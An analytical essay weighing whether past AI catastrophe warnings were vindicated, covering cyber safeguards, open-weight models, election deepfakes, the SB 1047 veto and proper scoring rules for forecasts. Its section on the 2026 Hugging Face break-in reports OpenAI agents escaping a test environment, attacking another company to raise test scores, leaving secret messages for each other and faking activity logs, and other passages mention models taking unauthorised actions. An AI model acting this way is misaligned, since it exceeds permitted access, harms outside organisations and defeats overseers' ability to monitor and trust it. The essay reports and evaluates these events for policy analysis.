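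Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which it says have additional safeguards. Those safeguards may be the reason, but the general public cannot use Mythos 5, and Anthropic's report would not include misuse the company had not detected.

### Models without safeguards

A fair test of cyber safeguards would compare the same model on the same tasks with the safeguards on and off. Some accidents in 2026 provide evidence of what happens with them off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The safeguards that protect released models were off, as is usual in such tests. The UK's AI Security Institute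 also switched off key safeguards for a test in July. Nolan reports that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during that test.

These accidents show that models without safeguards can do real damage, but not how much safeguards help, because there was no matching test with the safeguards on. The models also acted on their own initiative once they had a task, whereas the safeguards on released models are mainly meant to stop users who ask for something harmful.

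The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the safeguard removed about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made. The test measures capability, and whether the removal prevents any real attacks depends on whether attackers need the ability that the model lost.

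Users of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, can train it further to remove its refusals and run it without a classifier. If safeguards on closed models were the main reason there has been no catastrophe, one would expect trouble once open-weight models became as capable. The best open-weight models are only some months behind, so models roughly as capable as the closed ones of mid-2025 have been freely available for much of 2026. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to one. Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that models of that level were not dangerous enough for the people who had them to cause a catastrophe.

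The comparison is imperfect for several reasons:

- Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed models of the same date, so they cannot show what would happen if the safeguards came off the strongest ones. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have been public only since November 2026.
- The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from running them privately.
- People can misuse an open-weight model on their own computers without any company noticing, so lesser harms may go unrecorded.
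- Some protections work whichever model an attacker uses, such as police work, software updates, and checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA.
- Someone who can get past the safeguards on a better closed model has little reason to use an open one.

But if criminals still choose Claude when they could download a model that never refuses, its safeguards must hinder them less than the alternatives' weaker abilities would.

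### Why the risk from misaligned models stayed low

The researchers most worried about extinction in 2023 were thinking more of misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend, than of criminals. Anthropic assessed this danger in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It argued that its models were unlikely to be able to hide much of their capability from testers, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if those judgments were wrong. It rated the risk of catastrophe as low, up from "very low" in its previous rating.

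In October, METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

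This is the most direct outside judgement of why one leading company's models have not caused a catastrophe through misalignment, and it is evidence against safeguards being the main reason. Limited abilities are an even stronger explanation for 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker. If those limits had already made a catastrophe unlikely, there would probably have been none in those years even without safeguards, however much the safeguards reduced the remaining risk.

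METR had used similar reasoning in October 2025, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 could do so little.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their 2026 review as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. The review covers one company and does not assess misuse, where safeguards may have more effect.

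The protection that comes from models' limited ability also fades as they improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If limited ability has kept models safe so far, the lack of serious harm in 2024 is poor evidence that the safeguards of 2026 will be good enough for the models of 2027.

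### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Warnings about AI in elections could be checked at a known date, because more than 60 countries were due to hold national elections in 2024. A flood of propaganda was one of the four dangers raised in the pause letter. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation, including AI-generated material, as the most severe global risk over the next two years. Many commentators expected deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI) to mislead voters on a large scale and perhaps decide a close election.

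The fear had some basis. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

Twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. They promised to work on ways to label and detect deceptive AI content about elections, and to respond when it appeared on their services, but they did not commit to banning it. That month, the American telecommunications regulator ruled that an existing law against unwanted automated calls also covered calls that use AI-generated voices.

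The predicted flood of AI-generated election misinformation did not come in 2024. Meta reported that December that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about politics and social issues that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms during the year's major elections. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Stockwell, Hughes and colleagues, Alan Turing Institute, 2024) found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election, but the data were too limited to rule it out.

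The obvious self-negating explanation is that the accord and the companies' safeguards worked. Meta estimated that its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading American candidates in the month before the election, and OpenAI reported refusing more than 250,000. These figures count attempts, many of which were probably jokes. People could also use other tools. From August 2024, Grok, the chatbot on X, would make realistic images of the candidates with few restrictions. If refusals elsewhere had been preventing large numbers of these images, more of them would probably have appeared on X that autumn.

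Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, give a better-supported explanation in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They studied every case in *Wired* magazine's collection of AI uses in elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive. Some candidates, for example, used AI to translate their own speeches. When people meant to deceive, they could have made something similar cheaply without AI, by hiring an impersonator or mislabelling an old video. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that misinformation depends more on how much people want to believe it than on how easy it is to make. If so, the warnings were wrong about what drives misinformation, and there was little for the accord to prevent.

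The study covers only the cases that journalists found, so a deepfake good enough to fool everyone would be missing. Deepfakes may also do harm that election results don't reveal. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made with AI, a claim that was easier to make because people had heard about deepfakes. AI video was still poor in 2024, so the technology may not have been ready.

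On balance, the evidence is against the forecast that deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections, and suggests that the accord played at most a small part in preventing this. It doesn't rule out that deepfakes could overwhelm later elections. According to a count reported by Nieman Lab, campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads before the American midterm elections of November 2026, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024.

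### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Some critics think the warnings made matters worse. Marcus argues that talk of imminent AGI made governments too eager for the technology, gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and helped make them rich, although the people spreading such talk wanted to slow AI down.

Marcus offers a plausible story but doesn't measure how much investment or government interest the warnings caused. The best evidence for his story concerns earlier warnings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to found OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but worries about AI safety were among the reasons for founding both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei still cites safety as a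 reason Anthropic has to compete at the frontier, arguing that it can raise the industry's standards more effectively from there.

The order of events counts against blaming the warnings of 2023 for the rush to build and invest in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it quickly attracted millions of users. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, and Google was already hurrying to respond. All this happened before the pause letter appeared in March. Companies and investors could see the technology's commercial value without being warned that it might kill everyone, and the companies were already advertising its power themselves.

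Marcus's complaint also does not apply to the extinction statement, which did not claim that AGI was imminent. To blame that statement for the race, critics would need evidence such as board minutes or a government memo in which someone cited it as a reason to move faster. They would also have to account for any ways the warnings slowed companies down or made them more careful, which is just as hard to measure.

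## Do the 2026 claims of vindication and of false alarm hold up?

Much of the argument over who was right about AI goes back to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test and broke into another company's computers, and supporters of the bill said this proved them right. Other writers looked at the same year and suspected that AI doom was another predicted disaster that would never happen.

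### The bill and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against intruders, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause a "critical harm" or help someone cause one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and at least $500 million of damage by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

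*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) sets out the arguments people made about a California AI safety bill before anyone knew what would follow. Opponents said the bill rested on alarmist fantasies and would hurt California's competitiveness, harm small developers, and intrude on the federal government's responsibility for national security. Supporters said it mostly turned the companies' own voluntary promises into law. Anthropic warned that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years.

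Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That was a fair description in 2024, but it fits every precautionary rule. It counts against the bill only if the harm was also too unlikely or too distant to justify the cost.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not make that claim. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might turn out to be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

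### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, in what it called a "highly isolated environment". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information that would raise their test scores. The immediate harm was limited. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own.

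Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. According to a METR investigation, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, the law that California passed in place of SB 1047. Booth explains that companies have to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Mission Local adds that the duty covers incidents that occur outside an evaluation, and this incident began during an evaluation. The public therefore depended on the two companies to disclose information voluntarily.

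### "It turns out we were right"

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that people had called supporters of SB 1047 "doomers" and dismissed their warnings as science fiction. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, called the veto a mistake. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI said that under SB 1047 California could have started setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to prevent such incidents.

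Whether they were right depends on which part of the warning they mean: that AI would gain a dangerous capability, that harm would happen in a certain way, that a catastrophe was likely enough to worry about, or that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can break out of a company's controls and attack outsiders, and anyone who said in 2024 that they would not soon be able to do so was wrong. It was not the only one of its kind, since an OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company, and Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations.

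The evidence on mechanism is good but less complete. Anderljung and colleagues listed evading human control through deception among the dangerous capabilities they feared in 2023, and agents that fake their logs are an example of it. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, denies that the agents had "gone rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thinks the system cheated. Whether the agents cheated or went rogue would have made little difference to the company whose computers they entered. But if Woodward is right, the incident gives more support to warnings about AI that pursues a task by means nobody approved than to the theory that AIs will have alien goals of their own.

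A group of Dutch academics raised another doubt in a September 2026 letter to the magazine Vrij Nederland, asking whether the models had really escaped or whether OpenAI had lacked proper monitoring. Both could be true. The employee who spoke to Booth said that OpenAI did not by default monitor the system on which it evaluates models. Failing to monitor a capable system is one way people might lose control of AI, so the incident is not reassuring even if poor monitoring explains it.

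### What a small disaster implies about a large one

Someone at Anthropic had put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at about 10%. The Dutch academics' main objection was that no such figure follows from a hack. They are right, but the hack could still be evidence for the figure. The strength of that evidence depends on what people who thought the danger was small had expected to happen.

Suppose someone was undecided between two views before the summer. On one view, the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is 10%, and on the other it is 0.1%. Suppose also that, on the alarming view, an incident like this one was 90% likely by the end of 2026. The table shows how the incident should change this person's mind, depending on how likely it was on the reassuring view.

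| Chance of such an incident on the reassuring view | Credence in the 10% view afterwards | Chance of catastrophe, averaged over both views |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 9.0% |

The average was 5.1% before the incident, so nothing changes in the top row. That row fits people who expected AI to become good at hacking and companies to be careless, but thought extinction very unlikely for other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone. The bottom row fits people who had dismissed the idea of AI escaping control as science fiction. The incident counts against the second group's judgement but hardly against the first's. Much of Wiener's complaint is about the second group.

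The limited damage is not very comforting either. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been far worse. If the damage stayed small just because the agents were only trying to get help with a test, the break-in was a near miss. But a near miss at a website is weak evidence about how often agents would attack a power grid, or how difficult such an attack would be for them.

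### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener believes the bill would have covered the incident because there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text partly supports him. A developer would have had to report an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways, including a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The agents did the first, and the second arguably happened in the test environment. The reporting duty also had no exception for incidents during an evaluation.

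The word "demonstrably" is open to dispute. OpenAI could have argued that agents searching for test answers did not make mass casualties or $500 million of damage more likely. The attorney general could have answered that agents able to do this to one company might do it to a waterworks. The bill would also have applied only if the models exceeded its limits on computation and cost. Wiener's reading is reasonable, and he knows the bill better than most people, but the bill never became law, so no court will interpret it.

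Covering an incident is also different from preventing it. Several of the bill's requirements would probably have done little here:

- The cybersecurity rule was about unauthorized access to a model, misuse of it and unsafe changes to it. It was aimed mainly at people getting in, and in this case the models got out.
- OpenAI could already stop its agents, and did so once it discovered what they were doing. A legal duty to be able to shut them down would not have made it notice sooner.
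- The ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its models.

The safety protocol and the audits are more promising. A developer would have had to take reasonable care that its models did not pose unreasonable risks of critical harm, and an auditor who found that nobody was watching the test system might have objected. But the developer would have written its own protocol, and the audits would not have begun until 2026, so the first audit might not have been finished by July.

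The best argument that the bill could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face is that the state might have learned of irregular activity weeks earlier. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected such activity in May. If that activity met the bill's definition, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours, and the state could have asked questions before the attack. People outside the company can't easily tell whether the activity met the definition. The outside investigators had agreed to look at only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

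So SB 1047 would plausibly have made OpenAI report the incident and might have made it more careful, but the claim that it would have prevented the attack is a guess.

### Why two opponents have no regrets

Most of the members of Congress who signed the letter against SB 1047 did not respond to Mission Local or declined to comment. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna said the federal government was the better regulator and called for a national institute to regulate reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by rewarding success. He thought that method had caused the incident.

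This position is consistent, because one can accept that the danger was real and still think a state law was the wrong response. The incident also makes Khanna's diagnosis somewhat plausible, since agents that cheat to raise a test score are doing what one would expect if their training rewards had been based on high scores and too little on how the agents got them.

The weakness in Khanna's reply is that the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so for more than a year the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rules at all. Opponents could have foreseen this, since Newsom's own veto message allowed that California might well need to act alone if Congress did not. Khanna's reply also doesn't defend the letter's 2024 complaint that the risks were "hypothetical", a word that now fits agents escaping control much less well.

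### Being right about capabilities

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman makes a different case for vindication, which hardly depends on the break-in. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) argues that the experts who sounded reasonable kept saying AI was about to stop improving and were wrong, while those who sounded mad kept saying it would improve exponentially and were right. Bregman's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development and, in 2030, kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Bregman writes that the world is now five months ahead of that scenario.

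The forecasts about capability deserve the credit Bregman gives them. They were public, they went against what most people believed, and they came true. What they imply about catastrophe is easier to see if one splits the danger into two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance that very powerful AI arrives × chance that it then causes a catastrophe

Suppose that in 2021 someone gave very powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and thought such an AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their estimate of the overall risk was then 3%. If progress since then has raised the chance of arrival to 90%, their estimate should rise to 9%. An optimist who gave such an AI a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe should also triple their estimate, from 0.03% to 0.09%. Correct capability forecasts are therefore a good reason for everybody to worry more, but they do not show which of these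 two people is right, and the two estimates still differ by a factor of 100.

Being five months ahead of *AI 2027* has the same limit. The world has reached the early part of the scenario, in which AI speeds up AI research, ahead of schedule. That does not test the claims the later part depends on, about what goals the AIs will have and whether anyone can stop them. Bregman comes close to this distinction when he explains why the world still feels normal. He grants the sceptics a point and says the people who sounded mad were "right about AI capabilities".

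Bregman's two groups also leave out people who expect AI to become enormously powerful but doubt that it will kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, hold this view. AI's continued improvement does not count against them, because they expected it.

The advice in Bregman's headline is a separate matter. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, finds it absurd that someone who sees Armageddon coming should recommend phoning a senator. It is absurd if the catastrophe is nearly certain, but if the chance is 9%, phoning a senator, protesting and giving money to safety research are sensible, and "panic" is a bad name for them.

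### Mayan calendars and crying wolf

Marc Hyden's column *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (R Street Institute, 2026) begins with failed prophecies, including the claim that the Mayan calendar set the end of the world for 21 December 2012. Hyden makes the same argument as Ronald Bailey did in 2023, but with weaker examples, because people have studied working AI systems and seen one break into a computer, while the Mayan prophecy had no comparable evidence. Past failures are a reason to give a new prophecy of doom a low probability before looking at the evidence for it, but they are not a substitute for looking at that evidence. Hyden does not declare the alarm false, and leaves readers to decide whether to believe the AI industry or President Trump, who had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

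In late 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, chaired a discussion among AI experts and said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". In the same discussion, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

The writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse checked both claims. Victorians did fear that the shaking of trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several people had died, but she found no serious prediction that either technology would wipe out humanity. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. The relevant experts checked and agreed that there was no danger, but there is no such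 agreement about AI.

Hastings-Woodhouse noticed that people who accused others of crying wolf never quoted a specific failed prediction of an AI catastrophe, and asked for one on Twitter. Nobody produced a clear case. People instead cited calls to regulate models above a certain size. Calling for a rule is different from predicting disaster without it, though some of these calls were careless. In 2023, for example, an organization called The Future Society classed models trained with as few as 10<sup>23</sup> operations as potential threats to human existence, although developers had already released models trained with more.

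The search was small. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them followed Hastings-Woodhouse because they had the same worries. It is still better evidence than came with the accusation. Hastings-Woodhouse also named a condition for being wrong, which few people on either side have done: it will be fair to say that the safety movement cried wolf if no AI capable of overpowering humanity appears within ten years.

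Roose had also said that people were starting to discount the warnings, but events in 2026 contradict this. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post drew more than 100 million views. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to public anger about data centres, and part to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is evidence that people are still listening, but not that Coxon is right.

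### Objections to particular rules

After discussing the Mayan calendar, Hyden makes arguments that don't depend on whether past prophecies came true. Hyden opposes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. Hyden expects the bill to hold back medicine, the economy and the military while China overtakes the United States. Whether that is correct depends on how close China is and whether it would accept similar limits. Hyden is also objecting to a pause, which SB 1047 would not have imposed.

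Hyden would rather let companies regulate themselves, and points out that Anthropic has already caught foreign adversaries trying to use its models to build weapons. But OpenAI saw signs of trouble in May and its agents still broke into Hugging Face, which is evidence against relying on self-regulation alone. Hyden also says that chief executives can agree that more should be done more easily than they can act together, which is a common reason for having a law.

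Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, agrees with Hyden that sweeping new rules are a mistake but doubts that self-regulation will be enough. Lind observes that most of the industries that have regulated themselves successfully could not do the public much harm anyway. Lind would rely mainly on existing laws, with some changes, and regulate AI separately in each field that uses it, such as medicine or defence, because there is no "one" AI. The headline's comparison with Covid does not help the argument, because the pandemic killed millions of people and so could at most be an example of a bad response to a real danger.

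Lind's case for existing law does not depend on how the warnings turned out. Kohler and Klaus made a similar point in 2024, writing that developers already have a legal duty to take reasonable care that their products do not hurt people. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, which may show how well existing law handles a break-in that apparently no human intended. But rules written field by field fit the attack poorly, because it happened in a company's own test, before the agents had any job in a hospital or a bank. This also weakens Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored where people used a system.

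### The same facts with a different ending

If OpenAI's test environment had not failed in 2026, Newsom would have made the same decision in 2024 on the same evidence, but far fewer people would now call it a mistake. The attack can count against the veto only if it reveals something that Newsom knew or could have found out at the time. His veto message shows that he already took the danger seriously. The attack is much better evidence about OpenAI, which had private information about its agents and monitoring.

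Opponents of regulation can benefit from the same bias, and if Newsom had signed the bill, they could have reached conclusions as hasty as Wiener's. If the agents had broken out anyway, critics would have called the bill useless. If nothing had happened, they could have called it a costly response to an imaginary danger.

Several arguments do not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad. Wiener made one on the day of the veto, when he said in a statement published by the California State Senate that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Bores made another when he told Mission Local that people who work on national security prepare for an attack before it comes so that they can respond better.

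| Argument | Who makes it | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can drop voluntary promises | Wiener | Whether companies keep them when doing so is expensive |
| Governments should plan before an attack | Bores | Whether the plan costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent |
| Limits based on size miss dangerous small models | Newsom | Tests of models below the limit |
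| Federal rules would work better than state rules | Khanna | Whether Congress is likely to pass any |
| A pause in one country helps its rivals | Hyden | How far behind the rivals are, and whether they would pause too |
| Existing law is enough | Lind | Whether courts can apply it to harm that nobody intended |

The attack on Hugging Face should matter most for future decisions. Bores says the version of his bill that New York's legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident, and that the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying by OpenAI and others. OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53. Requiring companies to report when their agents break into someone else's computers, even during a test, would burden them little and be worthwhile even if a catastrophe is very unlikely. One can support that rule today and still think Newsom had good reasons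 in 2024.

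## How can warnings be scored fairly?

Scott Wiener says that supporters of SB 1047 were right, and Kevin Roose says that AI safety advocates have a crying wolf problem, but neither has a list of forecasts from both sides to check against events. Weather forecasters have kept such lists for decades, giving each forecast a probability and grading it by an agreed method. People could grade some warnings about AI the same way. For a warning about a single catastrophe, it is usually more useful to ask whether the people who acted on it or ignored it decided sensibly.

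### The Brier score

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs. The best known is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a warner gives each of 20 hazards a 10% chance, and two of them occur. The gap is 0.9 for those two and 0.1 for the other 18, so the score is

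(2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²) ÷ 20 = 0.09

Someone who said 0% every time scores 0.10, and someone who said 50% every time scores 0.25. The warner scores better than both, although 18 of the 20 events warned about did not happen.

| Hazards that occur | Chance of this, if 10% is right and the hazards are independent | Said 10% | Said 0% | Said 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
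| 1 | 27% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If none of the hazards occurs, the person who said 0% scores better. That will happen 12% of the time even if the warner's figure is right.

Squaring the gap is what makes the rule proper. If someone believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part does not depend on p, the stated probability, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating q, the probability they believe. Without the squaring, someone who believed 10% would expect an average gap of 0.18 for saying 10% and 0.10 for saying 0%. That rule would reward people for saying 0% about every danger they thought less likely than not.

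The Brier score distinguishes poorly between small probabilities. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year, a forecaster who says 5% will beat one who says 0.1% by an average of only 0.0024 a year. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who gave it 0.01% gets nearly the same Brier score as one who gave it 1%, but twice the logarithmic penalty. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. The logarithmic score is better suited to rare disasters, but it still does little to separate low forecasts until a disaster happens.

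### One warning, or twenty linked ones

With a single hazard, a warner who said 10% scores 0.01 if nothing happens, while a person who said 0% scores a perfect 0. If the hazard occurs, the warner scores 0.81 and the other person scores 1. So even when 10% is exactly right, the person who said 0% gets the better score nine times out of ten. The score for a single warning is therefore very weak evidence of who judged the danger better.

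Twenty warnings may not be much better than one if they depend on the same thing. Suppose that someone warns of 20 kinds of sabotage by AI agents, and that all of them will happen if agents learn to evade monitoring and none will otherwise. If the chance of that is 10%, there is a 90% chance that all 20 warnings will come to nothing together. For weaker links, a standard formula gives the number of independent hazards that would be about as informative as n linked ones:

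n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two of the hazards, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 hazards count as about two independent ones, and with 0.1 they count as about seven. Warnings about AI are often correlated because many depend on how fast models improve.

### Forecasts for the option nobody chose

People can check a conditional forecast only if the decision maker chooses the option it describes. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that this can tempt experts to misreport.

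For example, suppose a regulator can require safety tests or do nothing. An expert believes that a serious accident is 40% likely with the tests and 95% likely without them. The regulator will choose whichever option looks safer from the expert's forecasts, then grade the forecast for that option by the Brier score, where lower is better. If the expert is honest, the regulator requires the tests and the expert expects a score of 0.24, because a 40% event is hard to predict. If the expert claims that an accident is 99% likely with the tests, the regulator does nothing and the expert expects a score of about 0.05 for the honest 95% forecast. The false forecast is never checked, because the regulator never requires the tests.

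Research on decision markets, in which people bet on what would follow from each option, offers a remedy. The decision maker looks at the forecasts and then draws lots, giving every option some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a forecaster can then expect the same reward as from a separate, properly scored market for each option. For this to work, the decision maker must divide the score by the probability that the chosen option had in the draw. If the regulator gives the less attractive option a 5% chance, a forecast for that option counts 20 times as much if it is chosen. In the example, an honest expert now expects a total of 0.29 and a lying one 0.64, so the expert no longer gains by lying.

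Governments can rarely choose policies by lot. A minister would have to promise that, about one time in 20, they would choose the policy that looked worse, and keep that promise when lives were at stake. Making the chance tiny would help little, because a one in 1,000 chance means multiplying the score by 1,000, and few experts could bear the penalty for being wrong. Lots are more acceptable for small, reversible choices, such as which companies to audit first.

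*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking experts to forecast a stand-in for the result, then choosing an option outright based on those forecasts. People must be able to observe the stand-in whatever the government decides, as they could with a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. The forecast is then easy to grade, but its usefulness depends on how closely the test is linked to the harm. Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder discuss asking one expert for a recommendation instead of a set of forecasts. That works if the expert gains and loses along with the decision maker, which is hard to arrange for a catastrophe.

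### When a forecast changes its own score

Publishing a forecast can also change the event it describes. There may still be a figure that would prove accurate once published, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the forecaster will usually score better by publishing a different one.

In the earlier example, the government becomes more likely to act as the agency's published risk rises, and the only accurate forecast is 34.5%. Publishing that figure gives the agency an expected Brier score of 0.226. If it publishes 38% instead, the government is more likely to act, the true risk falls to 33%, and the expected score improves slightly to 0.223. The inaccuracy worsens the score a little, but the lower risk improves it more, because a 33% risk is easier to predict than a 34.5% one.

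The distortion here is small, but Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points in their simulations. For yes-or-no questions, they proved that a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the result. The rule would be absurd in practice, since it might pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can do this. Oesterheld and colleagues see more promise in prediction markets with many small traders, none of whom can move the published forecast enough to profit from steering events.

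A later paper, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, asks whether conditional forecasts solve the problem. They do guarantee that a correct forecast exists, as long as the conditions cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. But ordinary proper scoring rules still fail to reward it, for the reason the lying expert illustrates. Boeken and colleagues propose two solutions:

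- **Share the result.** The forecaster's reward depends partly on how well things turn out for the decision maker and partly on a proper score. The forecaster then has no reason to steer the government towards a predictable disaster. Forecasts for rejected options remain hard to police.
- **Remove the luck from the score.** The forecaster is graded only on the gap between the forecast and the true chance it led to, and gains nothing by making events more predictable. Estimating that gap takes more than one result. If two similar cities respond independently to the same forecast p, with results y₁ and y₂, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals the squared gap on average. There is no second world in which to repeat a global catastrophe.

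Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid-19 forecasters avoided the problem more simply, by predicting only the short period before any new public health measures could have much effect.
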